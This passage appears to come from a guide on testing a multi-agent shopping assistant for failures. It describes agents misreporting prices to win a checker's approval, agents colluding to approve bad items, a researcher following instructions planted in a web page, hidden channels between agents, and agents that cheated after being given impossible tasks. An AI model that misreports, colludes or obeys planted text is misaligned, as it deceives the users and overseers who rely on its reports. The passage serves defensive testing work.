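Testing one agent can be enough to rule out a chain, because a fault that runs from the page through the report to the order can't happen if the report never changes. If the report does change, the designer gives the altered report to the buyer and the checker and sees whether the order changes too. The result applies only to the inputs tested, since a researcher that ignores one planted instruction may follow a better one.

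Testing whether the researcher describes the shoes can't confirm the prediction until the model has been trained. An off-the-shelf model will probably describe whatever page it reads, since nobody has yet rewarded it for approvals. The prediction is that training on approvals will weaken this habit, so the designer should run the test before training and repeat it at intervals. The prediction is right if the reports gradually become less faithful to the pages while the approval rate holds steady.

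When the predicted failure is a false report, testing the checker first takes less work than trying to catch the researcher lying. If price makes no difference to approval, the researcher has nothing to gain from changing it. If cheap shoes do win approval more often, the next test keeps the price on the page at $140 and uses two versions of the researcher's prompt, one stating that the checker prefers low prices and the other that it ignores price. If the researcher reports a lower price only with the first version, that is good evidence that it adapts its report to the reward.

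Leniency is the fault that takes the most training runs to test. It applies to the version of the design in which the buyer reads the page itself and the checker approves only shoes that both agents back. Training the buyer beside a script that always backs bad shoes shows whether the buyer will learn to back them too, but not whether two learning agents would start doing so by themselves. To find that out, the designer has to train both agents together from many different starting points and count how often they end up backing everything. Simple simulated learners that see only "good" or "bad" would be enough for a first test.

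The operator can then test the whole assistant in a sandbox with an imitation shop and no real money, and then in a pilot where an employee confirms each order. Reid and colleagues note in their 2025 report that close human involvement in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear when the humans step back. The operator should therefore record what the checker decided before the employee saw the order, and count the orders the employee had to stop.

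None of these runs would reveal a link that is missing from the diagram. An easy way to look for one is to give the researcher a meaningless but distinctive phrase, tell it not to put the phrase in its report, and search the other agents' traces for it. The agents in the July incident usually began looking for ways to cheat after receiving impossible tasks, so the designer should also run this test with an impossible request, such as one for shoes cheaper than any in the catalogue.
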